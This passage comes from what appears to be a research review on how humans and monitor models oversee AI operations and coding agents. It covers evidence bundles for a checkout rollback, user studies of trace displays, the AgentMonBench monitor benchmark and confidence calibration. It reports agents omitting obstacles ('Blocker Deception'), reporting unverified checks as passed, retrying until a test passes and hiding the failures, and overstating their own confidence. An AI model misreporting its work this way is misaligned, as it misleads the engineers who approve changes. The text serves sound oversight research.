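| Trust: how far the record can justify a change | Avoid acting on unreliable text | Live table: authoritative; runbook: advisory |

A page of database documentation from the day before the release may have been accurate when written, but it would show no required column. A reviewer who sees the page's date next to the time of the release has a reason to distrust the page.

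Bilal and colleagues sort records into three classes of trust. Authoritative records include enforced policies and approved configuration baselines. Runbooks, tickets and reports on past incidents are advisory. Chat logs, outside documents and log text that users can influence are untrusted. An untrusted record may suggest a cause, but the agent must confirm it independently before using it to justify a change. Even an authoritative record can be wrong about a system's current state, since the system can drift from its approved configuration.

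Zhao and colleagues would add a baseline and the software version that produced the data, because log formats change between releases and a new format can be mistaken for new behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) would also record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy. The bundle should also mark missing data. Otherwise, the services with the most monitoring tend to look the most suspicious because they produce the most evidence.

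Pointers matter because agents can name the right cause without proving it, as the *Cloud-OpsBench* results showed. Zhao and colleagues cite further evidence from *OpenRCA 2.0*, a benchmark of 500 cases with labels for each step from cause to symptom. Agents named the right service 76.0% of the time, but gave a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time and the complete set of causes 20.7% of the time. A reviewer who follows the pointers may notice which steps are unproven. But reviewers may not follow them, and pointers don't cover records that the agent never opened.

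### Failed checks and rejected explanations

An agent that keeps trying until a check passes can produce a bundle containing only passes. Suppose a test fails half the time because the change is unreliable. The agent has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass in three attempts, and if it reports only that pass, the reviewer can't see that the change is unreliable. The bundle should therefore include each failed check and what the agent changed before running it again.

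The bundle should also include rejected explanations, for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues want an agent to consider several possible causes and record, for each one, the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best separate it from the others. In the checkout case, the agent might reject an overloaded database because its processors were only 35% busy. An engineer who knows that queries can wait for locks while processors sit idle would see that this doesn't rule out the database, but could correct the agent only if the bundle included the rejected explanation.

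A full list of failures and rejected causes could run to dozens of entries, and a reviewer with a live incident won't read them all. It seems sensible for the bundle to include only those that could change the decision, and to leave the rest in the trace.

### A complete bundle for the checkout rollback

In the checkout example, the agent might summarise its proposal like this: "Checkout slowed down after the 14:00 release. The previous version ran for three weeks without trouble and passed all its tests. Rolling back takes two minutes and will restore normal response times." Every sentence is true, and an engineer could easily approve the rollback based on this summary.

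Here is a bundle for the same rollback, from version 5.2 to 5.1. P1 to P4 are evidence pointers.

| Part | Entry at 14:13 |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Replace checkout 5.2 with 5.1 on all 20 production servers. Leave the database and configuration as they are. |
| Preconditions | 5.1 is still available to install: met (P2). No other release is under way: met (P2). 5.1 can write to the current schema: NOT MET (P3). |
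| Completed checks | Policy allows this rollback with approval: passed. Release tests for 5.1: passed, on the old schema only. Save a test order with 5.1 on a copy of the current schema: FAILED, no value for the required column "delivery_slot". |
| Canary plan | One server for five minutes, about 50 attempts. Stop at three failed orders or if order data stops arriving. The on-call engineer can stop it at any time. |
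| Rollback triggers and steps | On any stop condition, reinstall 5.2 within two minutes, then save a test order and confirm that it appears in the database. Orders that customers abandon are lost. |
| Evidence pointers | P1: traces locating the delay in checkout 5.2, 13:50 to 14:10, read 14:11, sampled. P2: deployment records, read 14:11, authoritative. P3: columns of the live orders table, read 14:12, authoritative. P4: checkout rollback runbook, last edited eight months ago, advisory. |

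The failed precondition makes it obvious that the reviewer should reject an action that otherwise looks routine, even if they have forgotten the schema change or never knew about it. The failed test order independently confirms the problem. If both checks had been missing, the canary would have limited the damage to a few orders.

However, the agent in the original example never opened the record of the schema change, so it would have had no particular reason to list that precondition. An empty "Preconditions" heading would not have helped, because the agent could have filled it with the two items that were met. The team has to require the schema precondition for every rollback of software that uses a database and have the system run the test itself, and that requirement provides most of the protection in this example.

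### The safer proposal

The failed test also points to the safer proposal of making "delivery_slot" optional before rolling back the software, starting with one server.

This proposal needs a new bundle because it can fail in new ways. During the canary, 19 servers would still run version 5.2, which expects every order to have a delivery slot. The new preconditions should therefore include that 5.2 can open an order without a slot, and that the warehouse software, which reads the same table, can too. Changing the column may also lock the table briefly, so the plan should set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, after which the database abandons the attempt.

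The team also can't undo the whole proposal at once. It can put 5.2 back on the servers within minutes, but it can't make the column required again until someone has filled in the missing delivery slots. The rollback plan should therefore leave the column optional and name someone to repair the data later. Removing the column would be worse, because it would delete the delivery slots customers had chosen since 14:00 and break the servers still running 5.2.

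If the slow code has a feature flag (a switch that turns it off without a new release), using the flag would avoid the database problem. Someone has to find the right flag first, and AWS notes that doing this by hand adds delay during an outage. AWS describes connecting its agent to LaunchDarkly, a service that manages feature flags, so that the agent can recommend which flags to change.

A weakness of the six-part bundle is that it has no place for such alternatives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every request for a human decision include the available options, the outcome at stake, the person who owns the decision and the reason automation can't make it. In the checkout case, one option is to wait. Customers can still buy things at three seconds per checkout, so the shop can take ten minutes to test the safer proposal.

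### How the bundle compares with ordinary change review

Software teams already use most of these parts. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* tells customers to prepare a recovery plan before a change and to keep releases small. Manifestly's *Rollback Plan Checklist*, a template from a checklist software vendor, asks the engineer to record the exact version in production, confirm that the previous version still exists, and check whether the release's database changes are reversible. That last check would have drawn attention to the new column, although a reversible schema change still breaks the old software if nobody reverses it.

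Some commercial agents now produce part of a bundle. AWS says its Ops Agent shows the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and runs nothing until someone approves. The agent then checks that the action is safe to apply and afterwards confirms that the problem has gone. This is AWS's description of its own product, but it shows that the format is practical to build.

Bilal and colleagues mainly add the link from each claim to a record. People reviewing a coworker's change can rely partly on knowing how careful that person usually is and what they have worked on before. They have less of this knowledge about an agent, which can state a guess as confidently as a measurement.

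Ordinary review also provides time and outside expertise that no bundle can. For a major change at Google Cloud, senior experts, including specialists in reliability and security, review the design, and building starts only after the engineer has dealt with all their feedback and each expert has approved. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes launch coordination engineers, who advise product teams from outside and can see across a launch that involves half a dozen teams. Someone in that role might well ask what the warehouse does with an order that has no delivery slot. The on-call engineer at 14:13 has only a few minutes and no panel of experts, and the bundle covers only what the agent and the team's template included.

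### Evidence for the format

Bilal and colleagues proposed the six-part bundle, and nobody has shown that it improves reviewers' decisions. They say that the format doesn't automatically make approvals good, and that which bundles help people intervene well is still an open research problem. The checkout example shows how a bundle could expose a flaw, but the example is invented and its flaw suits the format.

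Zhao and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 22 systems based on language models and found none tested in supervised operation, where a person approves each limited action before it happens. Two of the 22 could make changes on their own. Bilal and colleagues, who classify systems differently, count five planner-executors. The developers of Nissist, one of Zhao's two, ran a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but didn't analyse rollback or measure results in production.

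A bundle also takes time to read, and the full version would be excessive for restarting one server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that, before adding steps to a review, teams measure how long reviewers take to obtain the evidence, where they stop checking, and how often they approve without opening any of it. If most approvals at the online shop happen without anyone opening a pointer, more pointers are unlikely to help.

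## How presentation and omissions affect whether reviewers find errors

A reviewer can miss an error even when the bundle contains everything needed to spot it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how the display of an agent's work affects whether people find its mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser to do tasks such as ordering food or comparing prices. No participant reviewed a change to a live system, so the results apply to operations only by analogy.

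### Errors missed with the full action trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work in the standard display, which showed the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Even with this full action trace, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

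In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only if something seemed unlikely, so they could miss a wrong price that looked plausible. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and trusted the result anyway. Some people noticed a problem but could not fix it, so the error counts don't measure only how well people reviewed. Still, half of the people whose agent had estimated a price missed the estimate, even though they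 could see the full record.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text whose claims linked to screenshots. A specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For example, a search for a Friday train ticket has to cover Fridays, while a price for museum membership might assume that the family brings no guests. The full trace remained available beside each summary.

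| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants caught the most errors with the specification, but the comparison is rough because each format had its own three tasks, and the flowchart may have had the harder errors. The gap between 39% and 65% is about six answers out of 23. Participants returned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage may come from the extra checking it prompted, which would also explain the extra two minutes.

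On average, participants liked the full trace least but ranked it best for judging whether an answer was right.

### Why a reasonable process makes a wrong result convincing

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Participants caught errors least often with the flowchart, which emphasizes process the most.

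A bad process is a warning sign, which makes this reasoning appealing. Participants used the process to find errors, for instance when they saw that the agent had never checked one of the criteria. But a good process is much weaker evidence of a correct result than a bad process is of an error. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, skip a section or guess a price, and a summary of the plan looks the same whether or not the agent made these mistakes.

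A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a reasonable-looking process should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose that 70% of an agent's results are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, 905 have a process that looks reasonable, and 665 of those are right. Seeing a reasonable process should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate that a result is right from 70% to only 73%. As agents get better at planning, the gap between the 95% and the 80% will probably narrow, making a reasonable process even weaker evidence.

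The checkout rollback fits this pattern. An experienced engineer might have investigated the slowdown exactly as the agent did. But the steps are equally sensible whether or not the release changed the database schema, so they don't help the engineer work out whether it did, and the rollback's safety depends on that.

Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because the summary came with supporting screenshots, and several did not open all of the screenshots behind a claim. But leaving out the process altogether caused problems too, because participants found the specification and citation summaries hard to follow without knowing the order of events.

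### Faster checking with more misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

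| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The 41-second speed-up applies only to errors that participants found. Across all answers the effect was smaller (g = −0.29), and both intervals include zero. Accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They also imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected two of these with the standard trace and none with the new interface.

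The rise in confidence is a bigger concern. With the standard trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the right ones (5.05). A team could have used that doubt, for example by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, confidence was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so it no longer separated correct approvals from incorrect ones. Each figure for accepted wrong answers averages only 11 answers, and a larger study might find a smaller change.

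The green ticks may explain part of this result. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The study therefore tested a better layout of the agent's claims without independently checking them. Nobody has repeated the experiment with ticks based on checks made outside the agent.

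### When explanations help

These results match the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation, and that explanations rarely make this efficient. Most of the experiments it reviews found that explanations did not make people and AI together better than either alone. The only exceptions were experiments in which people could use the explanation to check the answer.

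Suppose an AI reports that 8,633 is not prime. It could explain that it tested small divisors and found one, which sounds reasonable but doesn't prove the claim. It could also write "8,633 = 89 × 97", which anyone can check in a minute without searching for the factors. Both explanations might be true, but only the second makes checking much less work than doing the task.

The comparison with doing the task matters because a reviewer can always do the task instead. If checking an agent's work takes as long as redoing it, the reviewer gains nothing from the agent and may stop checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which cumbersome communication led people to put in less effort or to spend longer checking than the task itself would have taken. In their own final study, many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between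 the two interfaces.

In the checkout case, diagnosing the slowdown from scratch might take an engineer twenty minutes. Reading the column list of the live orders table takes ten seconds, and saving a test order with the old version takes perhaps a minute. A longer explanation of why the release slowed down checkout would not make either check faster. By this argument, an evidence pointer helps a reviewer more than another paragraph of reasoning.

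The argument could become circular if researchers decide only after an experiment whether an explanation allowed people to verify the answer. It also covers only one recommendation at a time, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps and go wrong at any of them. Participants in the third study often checked the parts where correctness was obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A check therefore has to cover the claim on which the decision depends, because an easy check of an unimportant claim can do harm if it leaves reviewers feeling that they have checked the answer.

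*In Search of Verifiability* allows that explanations of an AI's reasoning may help developers find faults in the system or predict how it will behave on new cases. The team that maintains an operations agent could use them this way, but the on-call engineer reviewing a rollback needs the ten-second check.

### Three months with an oversight interface

The studies so far lasted about an hour per person, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour for at least five conversations a week. The researchers studied the tutors' experience of the work through weekly meetings, workshops and questionnaires, but did not measure how many errors the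 tutors found.

The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. After two months, the researchers added six features. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations by criteria such as length, and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. They also liked getting comments on their feedback and seeing the assistant change in response to it, but wanted both more often. The researchers had used the feedback to change the assistant only once. The features for saving conversations and messaging students mattered less, and some tutors used them for other purposes. For example, one saved conversations to discuss them with colleagues.

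A filter would suit an engineer reviewing a week of actions that an agent took alone. It is less useful for approval requests, since every request needs an answer. Sharing odd cases with colleagues could help with both tasks, because a colleague may recognise a problem that the reviewer has never seen.

No feature resolved the tutors' disagreement about what the assistant should do. One tutor realised that they had treated opposite things as problems in different conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to set it. Likewise, if nobody at the online shop has decided how long it can accept a three-second checkout, the engineer can't work out from any layout whether to wait for a safer fix.

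Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the work more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own methods. A participant in the study of summaries similarly complained that citations led people to check an answer only along the path the agent had taken. The tutor study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of use, so it can suggest features to try but can't establish how much they help.

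### Assumptions and missing searches

A layout can only present what the agent recorded. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then. The agent consistently made the opposite assumption for a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent therefore seems to have taken whichever price was easier to reach.

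Participants liked seeing assumptions in a list, and one ranked the specification highest because it showed what the agent had failed to find. But when the list was short or empty, two worried that it was incomplete. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the agent's search had been complete. An engineer reviewing the checkout rollback has the same difficulty with the unopened record of the schema change.

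### How AgentMonBench tests for undisclosed decisions

A second AI model, called a monitor, could read the agent's work and point out decisions that a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well monitors do this in software development. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

SpecGAP pairs detailed software descriptions with code that follows them. It deletes 484 requirements, four or five from most descriptions, and leaves the code unchanged. The monitor then has to find important behaviour in the code that the remaining description doesn't mention. For instance, software that ranks AI models needs a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and a different rule can reverse the ranking. The resulting code resembles the work of an agent that made its own choice where its instructions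 didn't specify one.

SilentSwap changes five behaviours in each program but leaves the description the same. For example, an altered program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the description requires an exact match. The program's existing tests still pass. For each change, the researchers wrote an extra test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered version, to confirm that the change was real. The monitor has to find the changes without seeing these tests.

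FeedbackTrace comes closest to reviewing an operations agent. It uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent did, such as planning a cleanup that could delete data the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees each session only up to the objection and has to name the decision the user most needed to confirm, citing one or two pieces of evidence. Two human reviewers agreed on the reference answer in 93 of the 100 sessions. However, users can object only to decisions they notice, so these sessions probably leave out the decisions that are hardest to notice.

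### How the evidence graph works

Sun and colleagues also propose an "evidence-grounded behaviour graph" to help monitors deal with long records. A program builds the graph by fixed rules, without using a language model. Applied to an agent's session, it works like this:

1. The program divides the session into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph that the agent wrote or a tool call together with its result, and each gets an identifier that leads back to the original.
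2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity into a "behaviour", consisting of a demand, an action and a response. In the checkout case, the demand might be to find out why checkout is slow, the action a search of the deployment history, and the response the agent's conclusion that the 14:00 release is to blame.
3. It groups behaviours that serve the same task into a "scope", and draws links between scopes where the record explicitly connects them.
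4. It shows the monitor the behaviours in order within each scope, and labels the latest task "current" and earlier ones "history".

For code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program starts with the parts of the code that match the task description, adds anything directly connected to them, and shows all of these parts next to the relevant passages of the description. In both cases, the monitor determines which decisions matter.

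The graph can connect scattered evidence, but like evidence pointers, it can't cover records the agent never opened. In the checkout case, a monitor would have to recognise that a record of the schema change should exist, or read the release itself.

### What the monitors found

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. This table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged across all eight, with the original record and with the graph.

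| Part | Understanding the decision or change | Locating the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

The graph helped monitors more with locating evidence than with understanding it. With SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol became better at locating changed code (0.46 to 0.67) but no better at describing what had changed (0.60 both times). In FeedbackTrace, the share of sessions in which a monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose by only 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra got slightly worse at naming the decision, from 0.513 to 0.508. Differences this small could easily be chance with 100 examples.

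Longer records made the task harder. Averaged over three of the models, the share of FeedbackTrace sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of the original records to 42% for the longest third. The graph raised the share for the longest third by about 11 points, more than it did on average.

Most of the remaining failures occurred when the models already had the relevant evidence. The researchers examined the mistakes three models made with the graph. In FeedbackTrace, each model failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions under one of the two scoring models, and the relevant events were in view every time, so better search can't fix these failures. But the researchers had switched reasoning off or set it to low for all eight monitors, and none of the eight was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026. A stronger model with more time to reason might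 do considerably better.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested this on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing and 50 that did not. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision, up from 46% without the graph, and 16% of the others, down from 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its alarms are little help in telling the two groups apart.

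In real use, fewer than half of the sessions may contain such a decision. If 10 in 100 do, GLM-5.3 with the graph would raise about five correct alarms and 14 false ones, while Luna would raise about nine correct and 76 false. An engineer might tolerate GLM-5.3's rate of false alarms for irreversible changes, but would soon ignore a monitor with Luna's rate.

Five demonstrations suggest what a successful review could look like. The researchers added the graph, review instructions and triggers to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ran each task once with these additions and once without. In one task, a check of an external service passed even though the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the additions, Codex reported that the live connection remained unverified, whereas without them it reported that the check had passed. An operations agent could make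 the same mistake with a health check after a rollback.

The additions also included checklists and prompts to stop and review, so the graph may not be what caused the improvement. The researchers adapted all five tasks from known problems and did not repeat the runs. More importantly for oversight, the benchmark does not measure whether people make better decisions when they receive the monitor's findings.

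### Obstacles that agents fail to mention

Agents sometimes leave out problems that arose during their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

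OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that stops work from going ahead. An omission affects a reviewer in the same way whether or not it involves anything like an intention to deceive. If an agent proposes a rollback without mentioning that it couldn't open the rollback runbook, the engineer will probably assume that it followed the runbook. The card's finding also means that a team can't count on a newer model to disclose more, even if it behaves better in other ways, so the team should test disclosure whenever it changes models.

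Agents may also lose information before they write their report. When a long session no longer fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), Codex has traditionally replaced earlier work with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges in its introduction to GPT-6 Astra that each summary can leave out details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With that model, Codex can keep notes across context windows. The log of tool calls is a safer source for reviewers because software outside the model can record it in full.

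### Which decisions an agent should disclose

OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, names the "legibility of agent activity" as a critical practice, meaning that people can follow what the agent is doing. This supports disclosure in general terms, but an agent that reports every decision produces the kind of long trace in which participants missed errors. It therefore also needs a rule for choosing which decisions to report.

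AgentMonBench has more precise criteria, which its human reviewers used to label decisions. A team could adapt them as instructions for an agent. Under these criteria, an agent must disclose a decision that breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task or the limits of the evidence, risks substantial rework or a wrong conclusion about causes, or would probably change the user's choice. Decisions that carry less risk and are easier to revise are still worth disclosing if they affect matters such as scope, quality, cost or compatibility.

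In the checkout case, the agent must disclose that it has not examined the release's database changes, because knowing this would probably change the engineer's choice. Its choice of server for the canary might be worth a line further down. Other cases will be harder to classify. Human reviewers changed a quarter of the labels that a model drafted for FeedbackTrace.

The timing of the disclosure matters too. In another Codex demonstration, the plan did not specify whether to prioritize accuracy or recall (the share of real cases that a classifier finds). Without the additions, Codex chose accuracy and explained this assumption in its final report, whereas with them it asked the user first. A disclosure in the final report is good enough if the user can still change the setting, but an operations agent has to disclose its assumptions before it asks for approval.

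### Choosing a layout

The evidence supports some choices about layout directly, while others are reasonable inferences that a team should test for itself.

| Layout choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show requirements and assumptions, each linked to its place in the action trace | Tested | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: people found errors faster but caught no more of them |
| Don't use a flowchart of steps as the main summary | Tested, weakly | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: fewest errors caught, but each format had different tasks |
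| Let reviewers filter past cases and share odd ones | Tested for the experience of the work, not for errors | Faas and colleagues: most of the eight tutors valued these features |
| Have a monitor flag undisclosed decisions | Tested on models, without human reviewers | Sun and colleagues: modest gains and many false alarms |
| Put unmet and unknown requirements above those the agent has met | Inferred | A participant suggested highlighting unverified requirements |
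| Use green ticks only for checks that run outside the agent | Inferred | Ticks based on the agent's own account may have raised confidence in wrong answers |
| Attach a quick check to the claim that decides the outcome | Inferred | *In Search of Verifiability*, from research on simpler AI advice |
| List obstacles, guesses and relevant records that the agent did not open | Inferred | The aquarium errors and OpenAI's tests |

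For the checkout rollback, the top of the bundle could look like this:

- Not met: version 5.1 can write to the current schema. Open the column list.
- Assumption: no customer needs a feature that exists only in 5.2.
- Not examined: the warehouse software that reads the orders table.

The requirements the agent has met, the graph of response times and the account of how it found the release would come further down. An engineer could read the three lines and open the column list in under half a minute. The third line is the hardest to produce, because the agent can report that it has not checked the warehouse software only if it has information that the software exists. A list of connected systems from the shop's records would be a better source than the agent's memory.

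## Estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong

If a team knew how likely each proposal was to be wrong, it could approve the safest ones quickly and focus on the rest. An agent can easily give its own estimate, but the estimate is usually too optimistic. Even after correction, it is often little help in telling right proposals from wrong ones.

### What the agent can be unsure about

An agent can be unsure about the state of the system, the cause of the fault, the effect of the fix or how much the checks cover, and each kind of uncertainty has its own remedy.

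| Unsure about | In the checkout case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | Do the sampled traces represent all checkouts? | Newer data or another source |
| Cause of the fault | Did the 14:00 release slow checkout, or did something else? | A query whose result differs between the two |
| Effect of the fix | Can version 5.1 save orders to the new table? | A trial on a copy of the database |
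| Coverage of the checks | Does any test save an order to the new table? | A list of what the tests exercise |

A single confidence figure doesn't show these differences. The agent in the checkout case could reasonably be 95% sure of the cause, but the engineer wouldn't know from that figure whether the old version can save orders. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tested an incident agent on ten faults they had introduced themselves. It named the correct cause every time, but only seven of its ten sets of recommended fixes were concrete enough to execute in full. One fix pointed to a software registry that did not hold the affected image.

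A team should estimate how likely the whole proposal is to be wrong, and compare that estimate with what actually happened. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying each step's chance of success fails when the steps depend on each other. Suppose that two steps each succeed half the time. If both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, they succeed together half the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, they never succeed together. Multiplication gives 25% in both cases. An agent's steps often depend on each other because one mistake can affect several of them. For example, an agent that misreads a version number may get the diagnosis, the check and the fix wrong.

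### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for sorting proposals because every proposal gets the same figure.

Sorting proposals requires discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right proposals from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right proposal has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

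The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of proposals, cᵢ is the stated confidence in proposal i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the proposal was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The agent that always states 80% scores 0.16. Suppose another agent also gets 80 of 100 proposals right, but states 98% confidence in 50 proposals, of which 49 are right, and 62% in the other 50, of which 31 are right. This agent is as well calibrated as the first, but its AUROC is 0.78 instead of 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.13 instead of 0.16.

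### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. This works fairly well for single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was about 7 percentage points (0.069).

Agents' estimates of their own work are much worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from real software projects. A second agent using the same model reviewed each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes were correct. The average estimate was 34 points too high for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro. AUROC was between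 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates barely separated correct changes from incorrect ones.

Estimates made before any work began tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), although the differences could be due to chance. Reviewing a plausible change may make the agent more confident. For one task, its estimate of success rose from 45% before work began to 82% after it saw the change, which then failed.

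Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Applying a standard statistical correction to the original estimates reduced it to 0.01, but this kind of correction doesn't change how the proposals rank. A team with past results can therefore fix overconfidence fairly easily, but it needs a better signal if the estimates don't separate correct proposals from incorrect ones.

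Newer models still have this problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used models as separate reviewers of coding work. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of the wrong work and 8% of the correct work, so its verdicts gave some indication of which work was wrong. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it rejected 60% of the wrong work and 58% of the correct work, so its verdicts gave almost no indication.

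### Comparing repeated runs

A team can also run the agent several times on the same incident and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of confidence. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared this with other methods, using five models on tasks such as airline customer service. Comparing the actions in the original run with those in three further runs gave an average AUROC of 0.71. Asking the model to judge its own transcript gave 0.69 and needed no further runs. Using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words gave 0.63. These averages use the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, so a team that chose a variant in advance would probably do worse.

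No method worked everywhere. Checking whether runs reached the same outcome gave an AUROC of 0.87 for one model on airline tasks. For another model on telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.34, which means wrong runs tended to get higher confidence than right ones. The second model succeeded on only 11% of those tasks, so the method mostly compared failures with other failures.

Runs that share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that one leading model was wrong 48% of the time when it gave largely consistent answers to a set of hard science questions. Confident errors often recurred when the wording changed, and an exploratory check found some of the same errors in other companies' models. In the checkout case, five runs could all recommend the rollback because none opened the record of the schema change.

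*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) points out that two runs can reach the same answer through different sequences of tools, a sign of uncertainty that comparing only the final answers would miss. An agent can check for this by repeating a read-only investigation, which takes time and adds load to the monitoring tools, but it can't repeatedly try the same fix on a live system.

### Training a separate estimator

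A separate program can estimate the agent's chance of being right. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example for cloud incidents. A language model first judged whether records of similar incidents gave it enough evidence to assess the case, and then rated the proposed cause against those records. A further step combined the two scores into one probability. The method needed only the text of the agent's proposed cause, so it could work with any agent. But the best model in that study, GPT-4, named the right cause only 43.4% of the time, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

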